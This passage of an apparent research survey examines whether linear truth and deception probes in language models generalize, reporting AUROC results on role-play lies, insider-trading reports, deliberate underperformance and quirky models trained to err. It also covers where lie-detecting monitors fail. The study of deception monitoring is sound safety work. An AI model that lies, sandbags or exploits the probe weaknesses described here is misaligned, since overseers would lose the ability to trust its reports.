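The last three columns come from tests that separate truth from a property that usually accompanies it. The likelihood test makes the wrong answer more probable, as described earlier. In the belief test, the model plays someone who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 but doesn't have to say so. In the compliance test, the correct answer breaks a formatting rule, such as "(13)" where the instructions require square brackets, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. The figures are AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

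| Training data | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Facts after honest or "untruthful" instructions | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Facts after honest or "dishonest" instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
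| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 129,776 true and false replies to shared prompts | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Statements in chat format, plus forced-opposite questions | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

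Every earlier probe failed at least one test. Their results were most uniform in the compliance column, where all but one scored far below 0.5. These probes ranked wrong answers that obeyed the instructions above correct answers that didn't, as we would expect if truth and obedience had coincided in their training data.

The new probe in the last row is also trained on questions whose instructions demand the wrong answer. For example, the model is told to always answer "No" and is then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers put both possible answers into the model's reply and label "Yes" as honest, although it disobeys the instruction. This has the same effect as adding rivals to the game.

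The perfect scores on the three special tests are weak evidence, because the researchers designed the new training data to pass tests of this kind. The persona scores are better evidence, since the training data contains no characters. But much of the gain there came from changing the token at which the probe was applied. Moving the probe of bare statements from the last token of the statement to the marker that ends the reply raised its score on separate prompts from 0.63 to 0.90, with the same statements. The forced-opposite questions added the last 0.08 and raised the compliance score from 0.11 to 1.00.

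The improvement was larger in the Gemma models. In Gemma 4 31B, the chat-format probe scored only 0.22 when both answers followed the same prompt, compared with 0.99 for the new probe. The probe trained on answers to "Did you lie?" passed all three special tests in that model, with scores of at least 0.99, but scored only 0.17 on the personas. It must have relied on some cue that none of the three tests covers. The new probe also did less well on fictional characters. In Gemma 3 27B, it scored 0.69 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books with a shared prompt.

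### Training on several styles

Probes can also pick up the style of a model's replies. Kumar (2026) tested this in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, using Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Kumar trained probes on false answers that the models were instructed to give, then tested them on replies in eight styles, such as pirate, sarcastic and formal. The score of the 27B model's probe fell from 0.993 to an average of 0.485 at the layer chosen on the original data.

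Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four.

| Model | Unseen styles, plain training | Unseen styles, varied training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.916 | 0.979 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.921 | 0.983 |

The probes in this table use a different layer of the 27B model, where a probe with plain training already reached 0.921. Most of the improvement from 0.485 to 0.983 therefore came from the change of layer. Training on varied styles clearly helped too, removing about three-quarters of the remaining error. The largest gain was on sarcasm, from 0.79 to 0.93.

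The probes probably detected the instruction to deceive, which stays the same when the style changes, rather than the lies themselves. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model had answered correctly despite its instructions. The probes flagged these examples as easily as the real lies, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for both groups in the two models tested.

Transfer was poor between kinds of lie that didn't share that instruction. Kumar also built a set of role-play lies and one in which the model contradicts its own earlier answers. In the 27B model, probes trained on one of the three kinds of lie scored 1.00 on that kind and between 0.15 and 0.77 on the others. Refitting them at the layer that suited the test data didn't improve the average. Kumar tested the style-varied probes only on instructed lies, so their scores of 0.98 are evidence of transfer between styles but not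 between kinds of lie.

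## No shared truth representation, or a badly fitted probe?

Kumar's probes were perfect on the kind of lie in their training data and much worse on other kinds. Probe performance drops similarly between trivia and arithmetic, and between plain facts and flattery. Researchers have four explanations, and better training data would help under only some of them.

On the separate-truths account, the model has no common representation of truth. It represents whether a sum is correct along one direction and whether a birthplace is correct along another, so a probe trained on sums can't classify claims about birthplaces. Azizian and colleagues take this view, concluding that a model's geometries of truth are "irreconcilable and highly task-dependent".

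A probe may fail to transfer even though the model has a common representation of truth, because the probe relied on something else that separated true from false statements in its training set. Marks and Tegmark explained failures on opposite statement sets this way.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* gives the mixed-generality account, in which some truth directions work in every domain, others work in a few domains or only one, and an ordinary probe combines them.

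On the missing-verdict account, if the model doesn't know a fact or hasn't finished a calculation by the layer being probed, its activations contain no verdict on whether the statement is true for any probe to detect.

One model can fit several of these accounts, depending on the domains. The misled-probe and mixed-generality accounts are especially hard to tell apart, because a spurious cue and a domain-specific truth direction both work in one domain and fail in others. Varying the statements within a domain can help distinguish them. A probe that detects whether a city and a country belong together fails on negated sentences about the same cities, which shows that it relies on a spurious cue. A direction that still worked on negated and reworded sentences about cities would be more likely to represent truth, even if it failed on arithmetic.

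### What each explanation predicts

| Test | Separate truths | Misled probe | Mixed generality | Missing verdict | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one domain, test on another | Chance | Anything from perfect to reversed | Good for related domains, poor for distant ones | Poor on tasks the model can't do | AUROC of 0.99 from definitions to empirical facts and about 0.6 from facts to flattery; accuracy of 0.07 from "larger than" to "smaller than" |
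| Train on all domains jointly | Good | Good | Good | Poor on those tasks | Close to single-domain probes |
| Test on a held-out domain | Chance | Better as training data become more varied | Good if a related domain is in the training data | Poor on those tasks | About two-thirds of the accuracy above chance with 41 training datasets, large losses with six |
| Cosine between directions | Near 0 | Low or negative, though truth is shared | High for some pairs only | Low, because the probes are noisy | Above 0.7 for two trivia sets, below 0.5 for most pairs |
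| Larger models | Transfer stays at chance | Better if truth grows faster than the cue | Depends on which directions grow | Better on tasks the model learns to do | Better on average, worse for some pairs |

The reversed scores are the clearest evidence against a strict separate-truths account. If two domains had nothing in common, a probe trained on one would score about 0.5, or chance, on a balanced set from the other. An accuracy of 0.07 requires some feature that varies with truth in both domains, but in opposite directions. That feature need not be truth, so a reversal shows only that the domains share something. In the ally-and-rival game of *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the shared feature was probably the expected answer, and a differently trained probe could still find the true bit.

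Only the missing-verdict account predicts that a probe will score low even when it is trained and tested on the same task. This fits the results on the five-city counting statements of Poulis and colleagues, where a probe trained on that task reached only about 0.75. The account can't explain the failures on flattery, because a probe trained on flattery scored above 0.95.

Comparing model sizes is a weak test, since most of the accounts don't predict which features should grow with size. In Garg's comparison, transfer to "smaller than" statements improved from LLaMA-2 13B to 70B, while transfer to negated cities got worse. This fits the misled-probe account, in which transfer depends on the balance between truth and one particular cue, but each model was probed at only one layer.

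Joint training doesn't help to choose between the first three accounts, although researchers have relied on it heavily.

### Three truths on three axes

Suppose each of a model's activations consists of three numbers, and cities, sums and films each have their own truth axis. A true statement about a city has the activation (1, 0, 0) and a false one has (−1, 0, 0). Sums use only the second number in the same way, and films only the third. This model has no common representation of truth. The table shows what three mass-mean probes would do, with their directions rescaled to whole numbers.

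| Training domains | Direction | Cities | Sums | Films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | (1, 0, 0) | Perfect | Chance | Chance |
| Cities and sums | (1, 1, 0) | Perfect | Perfect | Chance |
| All three | (1, 1, 1) | Perfect | Perfect | Perfect |

The joint probe gives every true statement a score of 1 and every false one a score of −1, although the domains share no truth representation. It can do this because each part of its direction separates true from false statements in one domain and has no effect on scores in the others. The probe trained on cities and sums gives every film statement a score of 0, whether it is true or false.

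The result also holds for more than three axes. If each domain has a different truth direction, and none of these can be written as a weighted sum of the others, some single direction always gives the average true statement a higher score than the average false one in every domain. An activation in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers, so a handful of domains can easily meet this condition. Noise can make the joint probe inaccurate, but its success on a handful of domains is close to what we should expect whether or not they share a truth representation.

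The opposite mistake is to conclude from failed transfer between two datasets that they have no common truth direction. In the introduction's toy data, which has a truth coordinate and a cue coordinate, a probe trained on the original data has an AUROC of 0 on the reversed data, and vice versa, even though the truth coordinate is the same in both.

In both toy models, single-domain probes fail on another domain and a joint probe succeeds. The models differ on a domain that the joint probe was not trained on. In the three-axis model, the probe trained on two domains is at chance on the third. In the cue model, the probe trained on the original and reversed data has the direction (2, 0), so it also perfectly classifies a new domain where the cue is unrelated to truth.

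### When the common signal is weak

Real models probably fall between these extremes. We can add a weak common signal to the three-axis model, so that a true statement about a city becomes (0.5, 1, 0, 0), where the first number is shared by all domains. False statements have the opposite signs. Suppose that there can be any number of domains, each with its own axis, and that every coordinate has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If a mass-mean probe is trained on equal amounts of data from k domains, its AUROC on a new one is

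Φ( √2 · s² / √(s² + 1/k) )

where s is the strength of the common signal, here 0.5, and Φ is the bell-curve function used earlier.

| Number of training domains | Common signal of 0.5 | No common signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 41 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Unlimited | 0.76 | 0.50 |

Training on more domains averages out the signals specific to each one and leaves the common signal, so the held-out score rises. Without a common signal, the score stays at 0.50. A probe trained on the new domain itself would score 0.94, because it can use both the common signal and the domain's own. Even a perfect estimate of the common direction would score 0.18 lower, so a gap between a transferred probe and an in-domain one doesn't prove that the domains share nothing.

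The directions of any two single-domain probes in this model have a cosine of

0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 0.2

Azizian and colleagues would call these probes near-orthogonal, yet they share a signal that can reach 0.76 on any domain.

### The evidence for a common direction

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* infers from joint training that domain-general directions exist. The three-axis example undercuts that inference, because the paper tested the joint probe only on domains in its training data. The probe also succeeded on the expectation-inverted set, where true statements are labeled "lie", and this shows how much a joint fit can accommodate. The closest the paper came to a held-out test was training on four kinds of factual statement and testing on flattery, where transfer was weak. Liu and colleagues' 79% has the same weakness, because it came from a probe trained on every test dataset.

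The researchers could reply that a direction that works in every domain is domain-general by definition, whatever it is made of. They define truth directions by what the activations encode, without requiring that the model use them. This definition is reasonable for monitoring a fixed list of domains, since the probe only needs to work there, but it offers no assurance about domains outside the list.

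Tests on new domains are better evidence for a shared truth representation. Probes trained on number comparisons scored 0.97 on Spanish translations, where wording alone gave 0.49. Probes trained on definitions transferred almost perfectly to empirical facts, and Liu and colleagues' probes reached about 70% on tasks absent from their training data. If the truth axes were strictly separate, all of these probes would score at chance, apart from whatever they gained from shared cues. Short factual statements, at least, seem to share a real signal. Held-out tests are weaker evidence when the held-out domain resembles the training data. Shared cues are therefore a greater worry in Liu and colleagues' data, where GPT-4 wrote false answers for both the training and test sets.

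### The evidence for separate directions

Azizian and colleagues found low cosine similarities between probes and failed transfer between some pairs of tasks. Both are weak evidence for separate truth representations, because a common direction can exist alongside them. Their comparison of a joint probe with the sum of seven separate probes is even weaker evidence. For mass-mean probes trained on equally sized, balanced sets, the joint direction is always the average of the separate ones, whatever the angles between them. This holds only roughly for the logistic regression probes that Azizian and colleagues used, but we would still expect the joint probe and the sum to perform almost equally under any of the accounts.

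The paper's best evidence against a shared truth representation is that probes trained on six tasks did substantially worse on a seventh than a probe trained on that task, and reweighting the six directions did not close the gap. If the only problem had been a cue that the six directions could cancel among themselves, reweighting should have closed it.

But the gap they report measures how far transfer falls short of an in-domain probe, and the weak-signal model shows that this gap can be large even when a common signal exists. A test of strictly separate truths would compare transfer with chance. Their threshold experiments found some above-chance transfer to unseen tasks, though part of it may be because several of the seven sets are trivia.

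The two sides therefore disagree about less than their titles suggest. Both have found that probes transfer above chance to some new tasks but do worse than in-domain probes on many of them. These results are closest to the mixed-generality account, though that account is also the most flexible of the four and would be hard to refute with a single transfer table.

### Known facts, obscure facts and a mixture

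Vicidomini's measurements are relevant to both mixed generality and missing knowledge. Vicidomini compared a single axis with a logistic-regression probe trained on the same activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B. The axis is the dominant direction of the differences between the activations for true and false versions of the same sentence, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Vicidomini tested both methods on held-out pairs.

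| Sentences | Single axis | Full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts the model could complete | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

Both methods lose about 0.14 from common facts to CounterFact. The model completed only 64 of 200 sampled CounterFact sentences correctly (32%), so much of this loss probably comes from facts it doesn't know. Vicidomini counted a fact as known only if the right answer appeared within eight tokens, so 32% is a lower bound on the share the model knows.

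When TruthfulQA is mixed in, the probe loses almost nothing, but the axis loses another 0.15. Vicidomini's explanation is that the truth direction varies with the material, so a single axis can't fit all of it well, while the probe can combine several directions.

A simpler reason the axis may do badly is that the method finds the largest difference within pairs and uses labels only to decide which end is "true". On a mixture of affirmative and negated sentences, the method's leading direction had a cosine of 0.959 with the polarity-sensitive direction t_P and only 0.157 with the general direction. On a mixture of datasets, it could similarly have followed something other than truth. The full probe was trained on the same mixture, so its 0.841 is a joint-training score, which the three-axis model could also produce.

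### Choosing which part of the activations a probe may use

If a probe relies on misleading cues, preventing it from using them should improve transfer. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, where OOD (out-of-distribution) means unlike the training data. They trained probes on role-play lies and tested them on three other datasets. In one, the model reports on its insider trading, in another it is asked to confirm the trading, and in the third it deliberately underperforms.

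They described each activation by its position along the top 100 principal components of the role-play data, the directions in which that data varied most. A probe trained on the test data using only these components scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the components contained the information a probe needed. The question was whether a probe with weights fitted to role-play could use it.

For each test set, Yoo and Skapars started with no components and repeatedly added the one that most improved the AUROC, refitting the weights on role-play data each time. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average. They also tried selecting components without test data. A language model looked at the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, described the contrast, and rated from 1 to 10 how well it would generalize. They kept the 19 components that were rated 6, the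 highest rating given, in two separate runs.

| Components available to the role-play probe | Insider trading report | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| All of the activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Chosen by the language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen using test-set labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

On the third set, where the model is asked to confirm its insider trading, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

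The last row is weaker evidence for the misled-probe account than it appears, because the search used labels from the test dataset. Among 100 components, some will separate the test classes for reasons unrelated to role-play, and the role-play data will give some of those the right sign by accident. Selecting those components could produce a good probe even in a model with no shared representation. Yoo and Skapars scored each probe on test examples that the search had not used. This guards against memorizing individual examples, but not against accidental matches that hold across the whole dataset.

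The language model's choices are better evidence because it made them without test data. They closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the label-guided one on the insider trading reports, and 25% on underperformance. When Yoo and Skapars instead kept the components that the role-play probe weighted most heavily, transfer was no better than with the full activation. The probe had apparently relied most on features specific to role-play, as expected under the misled-probe account.

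These results come from one model, one layer and one training set. Every dataset involves deception, which makes the domains more alike. Yoo and Skapars did not test whether the chosen components affect what the model writes.

### Why training might produce a truth direction

These experiments don't explain why a model would develop a common truth direction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that it helps the model predict text, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false statements near other false ones. A model that represents "the moon landing was a hoax" as false can then assign a higher probability to the claim that the Earth is flat in the next clause.

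They looked for this clustering in 2,913 news articles whose event mentions carry factuality labels. About 2.1% of the mentions were labelled certainly false, and two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. That is a modest effect. Given one false mention, the chance that another in the same article is false rises from about 2% to

0.0009 / 0.0209 ≈ 4%

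The labels also describe events, so an article that correctly reports that a meeting did not take place may count as containing a false mention.

To study the idea in isolation, Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences of a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute. Either both attributes were correct or both were random. If a share ρ of the sequences is true, a model that infers which kind it is dealing with saves up to

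−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits when it predicts the last attribute. This is 1 bit when half the sequences are true, and about 0.08 bits at the 99% they used in most experiments.

A one-layer model memorized the correct attributes within about 1,000 training batches, but a linear classifier could not separate true sequences from false ones until after about 7,500, when the separation appeared suddenly. At the same time, the model became less confident of the correct second attribute when the first was false. The separation still appeared when 99.9% of the sequences were true, but not when all of them were.

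The mechanism compares the attribute the model expects from memory with the one in the text, by combining a signal for the first with an opposite signal for the second. If the attributes match, the signals cancel. If not, they leave a remainder whose direction depends on the particular subject and attribute.

A simplified case shows how this becomes a truth direction. Suppose that every activation has a fixed component of 1, and that false sequences also have a remainder of length 1 at right angles to it. The remainders point in many directions, so no flat boundary separates them from the true cases, which sit in the middle. The network then rescales every activation to length 1, a standard step called layer normalization. A true sequence keeps its fixed component of 1, while a false one is left with

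1 / √(1² + 1²) ≈ 0.71

A threshold of 0.85 on the fixed component now separates them. Ravfogel and colleagues proved, for their simplest model, that the separation depends on this rescaling.

Ravfogel and colleagues found similar behaviour in larger networks. In Llama-3-8B, the correct answer to a factual question was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the average activations for true and false sentences made the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences. Other features of Llama's training data could also produce these effects, and they present their mechanism as one possible explanation.

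The theory only partly supports a common direction. Text mixes birthplaces with capitals and currencies, so a signal that carried over between relations would be more useful than a separate signal for each. But the experiments did not test this, because the artificial data had a single relation, and when Ravfogel and colleagues trained on real facts from CounterFact, they used one relation at a time and left generalization between relations to future work. A model trained on several relations might compute a separate mismatch signal for each and combine them only when predicting the next word, much like the three-axis model with its joint probe.

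The mechanism also needs a remembered attribute to compare with the text. It could apply to a statement about the capital of France, but checking 37 + 15 = 52 may require a calculation, and an insincere agreement with a user involves no stored fact about the agreement itself. A direct test would be to train a small model on text that mixes several relations with a common truth label, fit a probe on all but one relation, and apply it to the one left out.

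## How to test whether a truth probe generalizes

One way to hold out data is to fit a probe on all relations but one and test it on the remaining relation. Other designs differ in what is new to the probe at test time, so a probe can pass one test and fail another.

### What each held-out test can show

| Test | What is new to the probe | Example | What could produce a pass without a truth signal |
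|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Individual examples | New city sentences from the same template | Any cue in the dataset |
| Held-out topic | Subject matter | Cities to companies | False statements that are improbable on every topic |
| Held-out format | Sentence form or prompt | Statements to questions with answers | Close association between a subject and its answer |
| Held-out task family | Kind of judgement | Trivia to reading comprehension | A shared style in machine-written false answers |
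| Easy to hard | More difficult examples | Small sums to large ones | A shortcut that works at every difficulty |
| New label source | Who or what decides the label | Researchers' statements to the model's own graded answers | The model's confidence |

A random split gives an in-domain score to compare transfer scores against, but it doesn't measure how the probe performs on other data. It can also leak test information into training. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* uses lie-detection data with 6 to 12 transcripts of each statement, and it keeps all the transcripts of a statement on the same side of the split. Splitting by transcript would have let the probe train on statements that reappear in the test set.

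A held-out task family usually also differs from the training data in topic, format and difficulty, so if a probe fails there, it is hard to tell why without the narrower tests. To show that a direction is universal, researchers need to test it on a domain outside the training pool, because a probe trained jointly on several domains can succeed on all of them even if they have no truth-related feature in common.

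Easy-to-hard tests matter because people can label easy examples reliably but want a probe mainly for the hard ones. A probe may score lower on hard examples because they contain less information for any probe to find. Garg showed this with small transformers trained to combine the results of simulated scientific studies. On noisier studies, the share of variance in the studies' total weight that a probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the maximum explainable from the inputs also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe explained about the same fraction of that maximum as before (82%, compared with 78%).

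### Models trained to err when a name appears

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether a probe still tracks the truth when the model answers incorrectly. They wrote 12 sets of questions with two possible answers and fine-tuned eight open models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, on each set to produce 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contains Bob. In Bob's version of addition, the first digit of the sum is one too high, so the model accepts 37 + 15 = 62 and rejects 52.

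As with the allies and rivals in the secret-bit game, only Bob's prompts separate the correct answer from the model's output. Mallen and colleagues also ranked the examples in each set by difficulty, using measures such as the size of the smaller number in a sum, and labeled the easiest quarter easy and the hardest quarter hard. In the main test, they trained probes on Alice's easy examples and applied them to Bob's hard ones.

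They reported how much of the gap between a floor score and a ceiling score the probe recovers. Garg used the same ratio, but with a wording-only floor and a different ceiling. Here the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on Alice's correct labels and tested in Alice's contexts. The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels in Bob's contexts, so it estimates how much truth someone would get from the model's untruthful output. Averaged over the datasets, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best method was logistic regression on contrast pairs, which uses the activations for the same prompt with each of the two possible answers appended. It scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap, and recovered 89% when the test examples were no harder than the training examples.

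The ratio becomes unstable when the floor and ceiling are close. For questions about capital cities, they were 0.89 and 0.93, because the models had not learned Bob's mistake well. Ordinary logistic regression had a ratio of −0.93 there, although its AUROC was about 0.85, only 0.04 below the floor. For questions about authors, the floor and ceiling were both 0.64, and the ratios ranged from about −24 to 5. Mallen and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging the AUROCs before computing the overall ratio, but readers also need the raw scores.

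These results are good evidence that a model can keep a usable truth signal while it gives wrong answers. However, the models were only fine-tuned briefly to give wrong answers that followed simple rules. Most were trained through small added adjustments that left their original weights fixed, which might have preserved the earlier representation of truth. This explains little of the result, because full fine-tuning lowered the average recovery across methods only from 56% to 53%. The study did not include a model that deceives for its own reasons.

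Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untrustworthy answers without any examples of them. They trained probes at every layer on Alice's easy examples, fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the probes' outputs, and measured how far a new example lay from its mean. With the best probes, this distance separated Bob's hard examples from Alice's hard examples with an average AUROC of 0.95. This is less likely to be a response to the name alone, because the AUROC was lower, between 0.69 and 0.90, on capital cities, where the models behaved almost the same for both names.

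### Sixty-nine changes between training and test

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, built a broader testbed for reward models, which judge which of two responses follows an instruction better. The labels reflect how well a response follows the instruction rather than whether it is true, but the methods they tested include some truth-probing methods, such as a mass-mean direction.

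"Generalization Analogies" uses 69 pairs of training and test sets. In some pairs, the two sets are very different, such as Python problems and questions about US history. In others, the test set exposes a particular mistake that the training set allows. For example, the better responses are always shorter in one training set and always longer in its test set. In another test set, the prompts offer the model $100 to disobey.

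The distance between training and test data was a poor guide to difficulty. A reward model fine-tuned from LLaMA-30B on Python problems was 84% accurate on US history. It did much worse on test sets designed to expose mistakes, where it often preferred whichever response was more probable as text. Overall, it chose the more probable response on 70% of the test examples and the correct response on 66%. Larger models generalized better when the test data was distant from the training data, but not when it was designed to expose mistakes.

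Clymer and colleagues put the 15 most challenging pairs into a benchmark and scored each method with

(S − Z) / T

where S is the method's test accuracy after training on the source data, Z is the accuracy of picking the more probable response, and T is the accuracy the model can reach when it trains on the target task. For T, they used a version of the test data with the misleading cues removed where necessary, since a model trained on the cues would make the reference too high. The maximum score on the benchmark is about 48%.

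| Method | In-domain accuracy | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean direction | 86% | 12% |
| Fine-tuning | 94% | 4% |
| Contrast-Consistent Search | 53% | 4% |
| Random guessing | 50% | −1% |

The mass-mean direction transferred best despite its lower in-domain accuracy, but it was close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 pairs, and the average of 12% does not show this. On the pairs built to expose mistakes, random guessing scores +8%, because the more probable response is usually wrong there and the baseline Z falls below chance. A gain over a baseline therefore means little until the baseline has been compared with guessing.

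Several later testbeds address parts of the same problem. Liars' Bench and the persona tests in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* test detectors on kinds of lie they weren't trained on. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without stating it. The word appears in neither the model's training data nor its prompt. Methods that use only the model's replies and methods that use its activations both recovered the word. This tests whether a researcher can extract hidden knowledge, but not whether a truth probe transfers. *MechELK* (2026) reports results on "Quirky LM", which it describes as 1,200 factual questions. Mallen and colleagues used 12 datasets, so scores from the two papers may not be comparable.

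### Probes fitted without truth labels

If reliable labels exist only for easy examples, a method without labels could train directly on the hard ones. Contrast-Consistent Search, from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), fits a probe to contrast pairs by minimizing

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ is the probe's output for a question followed by "yes" and p⁻ is its output for the same question followed by "no". The second term stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything, which would leave a loss of 0.25.

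Before fitting, the method subtracts the average activation of all the "yes" examples from the activation of each one, and does the same for "no". This removes the most prominent difference within a pair, the answer word. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge either.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, generalized this objection by proving that arbitrary features, not only knowledge, can satisfy the consistency condition. Suppose a probe outputs 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" whenever the question mentions a city, and the reverse for every other question. Its two outputs always add up to one and are never uncertain, so its loss is zero, the same as for a perfect truth probe. If the activations contain both features, the loss doesn't favour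 truth. In their experiments, unsupervised methods could pick out a different prominent feature instead of knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect future unsupervised methods to have the same problem, for instance in distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it is simulating knows.

The quirky models show what happens when the data changes. The table gives the share of the gap recovered on Bob's hard examples. The second unsupervised method, CRC, uses the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most.

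| Method and training data | All models | Mistral 7B, one template | Mistral 7B, varied templates | Mistral 7B, varied with a standard ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pairs, Alice's easy examples | 75% | 87% | 83% | 65% |
| Contrast-Consistent Search, Alice's easy examples | 54% | 67% | −1% | 52% |
| Contrast-Consistent Search, all examples | 15% | 23% | −5% | 39% |
| CRC, Alice's easy examples | 54% | 59% | 6% | 64% |
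| CRC, all examples | 36% | 35% | −5% | 67% |

Both unsupervised methods did worse when trained on all the examples, the use that was supposed to justify them. The mixture of Alice's and Bob's prompts may have made something other than truth more prominent, as Farquhar and colleagues' argument would predict. A wrong choice of sign can't explain the worse results, because Mallen and colleagues used Alice's correct labels to set the sign when training on all the examples.

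Using ten or more differently worded templates reduced the unsupervised methods' recovery to almost nothing but hardly affected logistic regression. The unsupervised methods improved again when every prompt ended with the question "Is the statement factually correct?" CRC then slightly outperformed logistic regression on the full set of examples, though this comparison involves a single model.

The advantage of the unsupervised probes was that their in-domain scores predicted their transfer scores well and that they rarely switched to tracking the model's output. Supervised probes sometimes made this switch in late layers, even when their in-domain scores were high.

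### Choices that change the score

A researcher with labelled test data can easily inflate a transfer score without meaning to, most commonly by picking the layer that scores best on that data. Suppose that a probe's true transfer AUROC is 0.60 at each of 32 layers, and that the measured scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest of the 32 scores will average about 0.66. Neighbouring layers usually have similar errors, so the inflation is smaller in practice.

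Mallen and colleagues avoided this by choosing the earliest layer that keeps at least 95% of the best in-domain advantage over chance. If the best in-domain AUROC is 0.98, they take the first layer where the probe reaches 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.48 ≈ 0.956. The rule favours middle layers over late ones, where their probes often followed the model's output. It uses no test data, but it can't guarantee a good choice. In Vicidomini's experiment, the probe at a layer chosen on affirmative statements reversed the ranking of negated ones.

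Repeated training runs also make it tempting to pick the result with the best test score. The *Audits* study ran each configuration 64 times, with different data splits and random starting points, and its contour plots show the best run on the test set. For a small probe that used only the text of Mistral's exchanges, the best run scored 0.806 and the average was 0.777. The study reports both and chooses its training settings by cross-validation on the source data alone.

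The sign of a direction is another choice, because unsupervised methods find a line through activation space without determining which end is true. Mallen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that some random directions rank examples well once their signs are set using labels. They therefore compared their probes with random directions whose signs they had set on the source data, and found that fairly accurate ones were not rare. A few labelled examples from the new domain may be enough to choose the sign correctly, but the use of those labels should be reported with the result.

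Many probes first subtract each coordinate's mean and divide by its standard deviation. Researchers can compute these statistics on the source data or on the test data, without using the test labels. For a linear probe, changing the means shifts every score by the same amount, which affects the threshold but not the AUROC. Changing the standard deviations changes the weight of each coordinate, which can change the ranking of scores and therefore the AUROC. The *Audits* study compared both versions for probes trained on instructed lies and tested on other kinds of lies. On the convincing game, the AUROCs differed by at most 0.014, averaged over models. On the harm-pressure sets, they differed by up to 0.04 on average and up to 0.11 for a single model.

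Subtracting the test data's average is also risky unless the batch is balanced between true and false statements. Suppose that true statements in a new domain score 50 on average and false ones 10, each with a standard deviation of 10. If we subtract the average of a balanced batch, 30, a threshold of 0 correctly labels about 98% of the true statements. In a batch with nine true statements for every false one, the average is 46, and the same threshold labels about a third of the true statements false. Clymer and colleagues avoid the problem by giving a method only one test example at a time.

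### From a ranking to an alarm

The AUROC summarizes a probe's performance across all thresholds, but a monitor uses only one. Suppose the scores of honest and lying replies form bell curves of equal width, and we set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of honest replies.

| AUROC | Share of lies flagged |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 83% |
| 0.95 | 50% |
| 0.80 | 13% |
| 0.67 | 4% |

If one reply in 100 is a lie, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 and a threshold that flags 1% of honest replies can raise 50 correct alarms and 99 false ones for every 10,000 replies. If all the scores shift towards "lie" by one standard deviation in a new domain, the AUROC stays at 0.95, but the same threshold produces 84 correct alarms and about 915 false ones. A transfer test for a monitor should therefore keep the threshold from the source data and report how many honest replies it flags on the new data.

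Averages over test sets can hide such failures, as well as reversals. In the *Audits* study, transferred probes had an average AUROC of 0.67 at the largest training size, compared with 0.99 in-domain. Individual scores ranged from 0.47 for Mistral on one kind of lie to 0.87 for Qwen on another. One of the four test sets is a subset of another, so some replies count twice.

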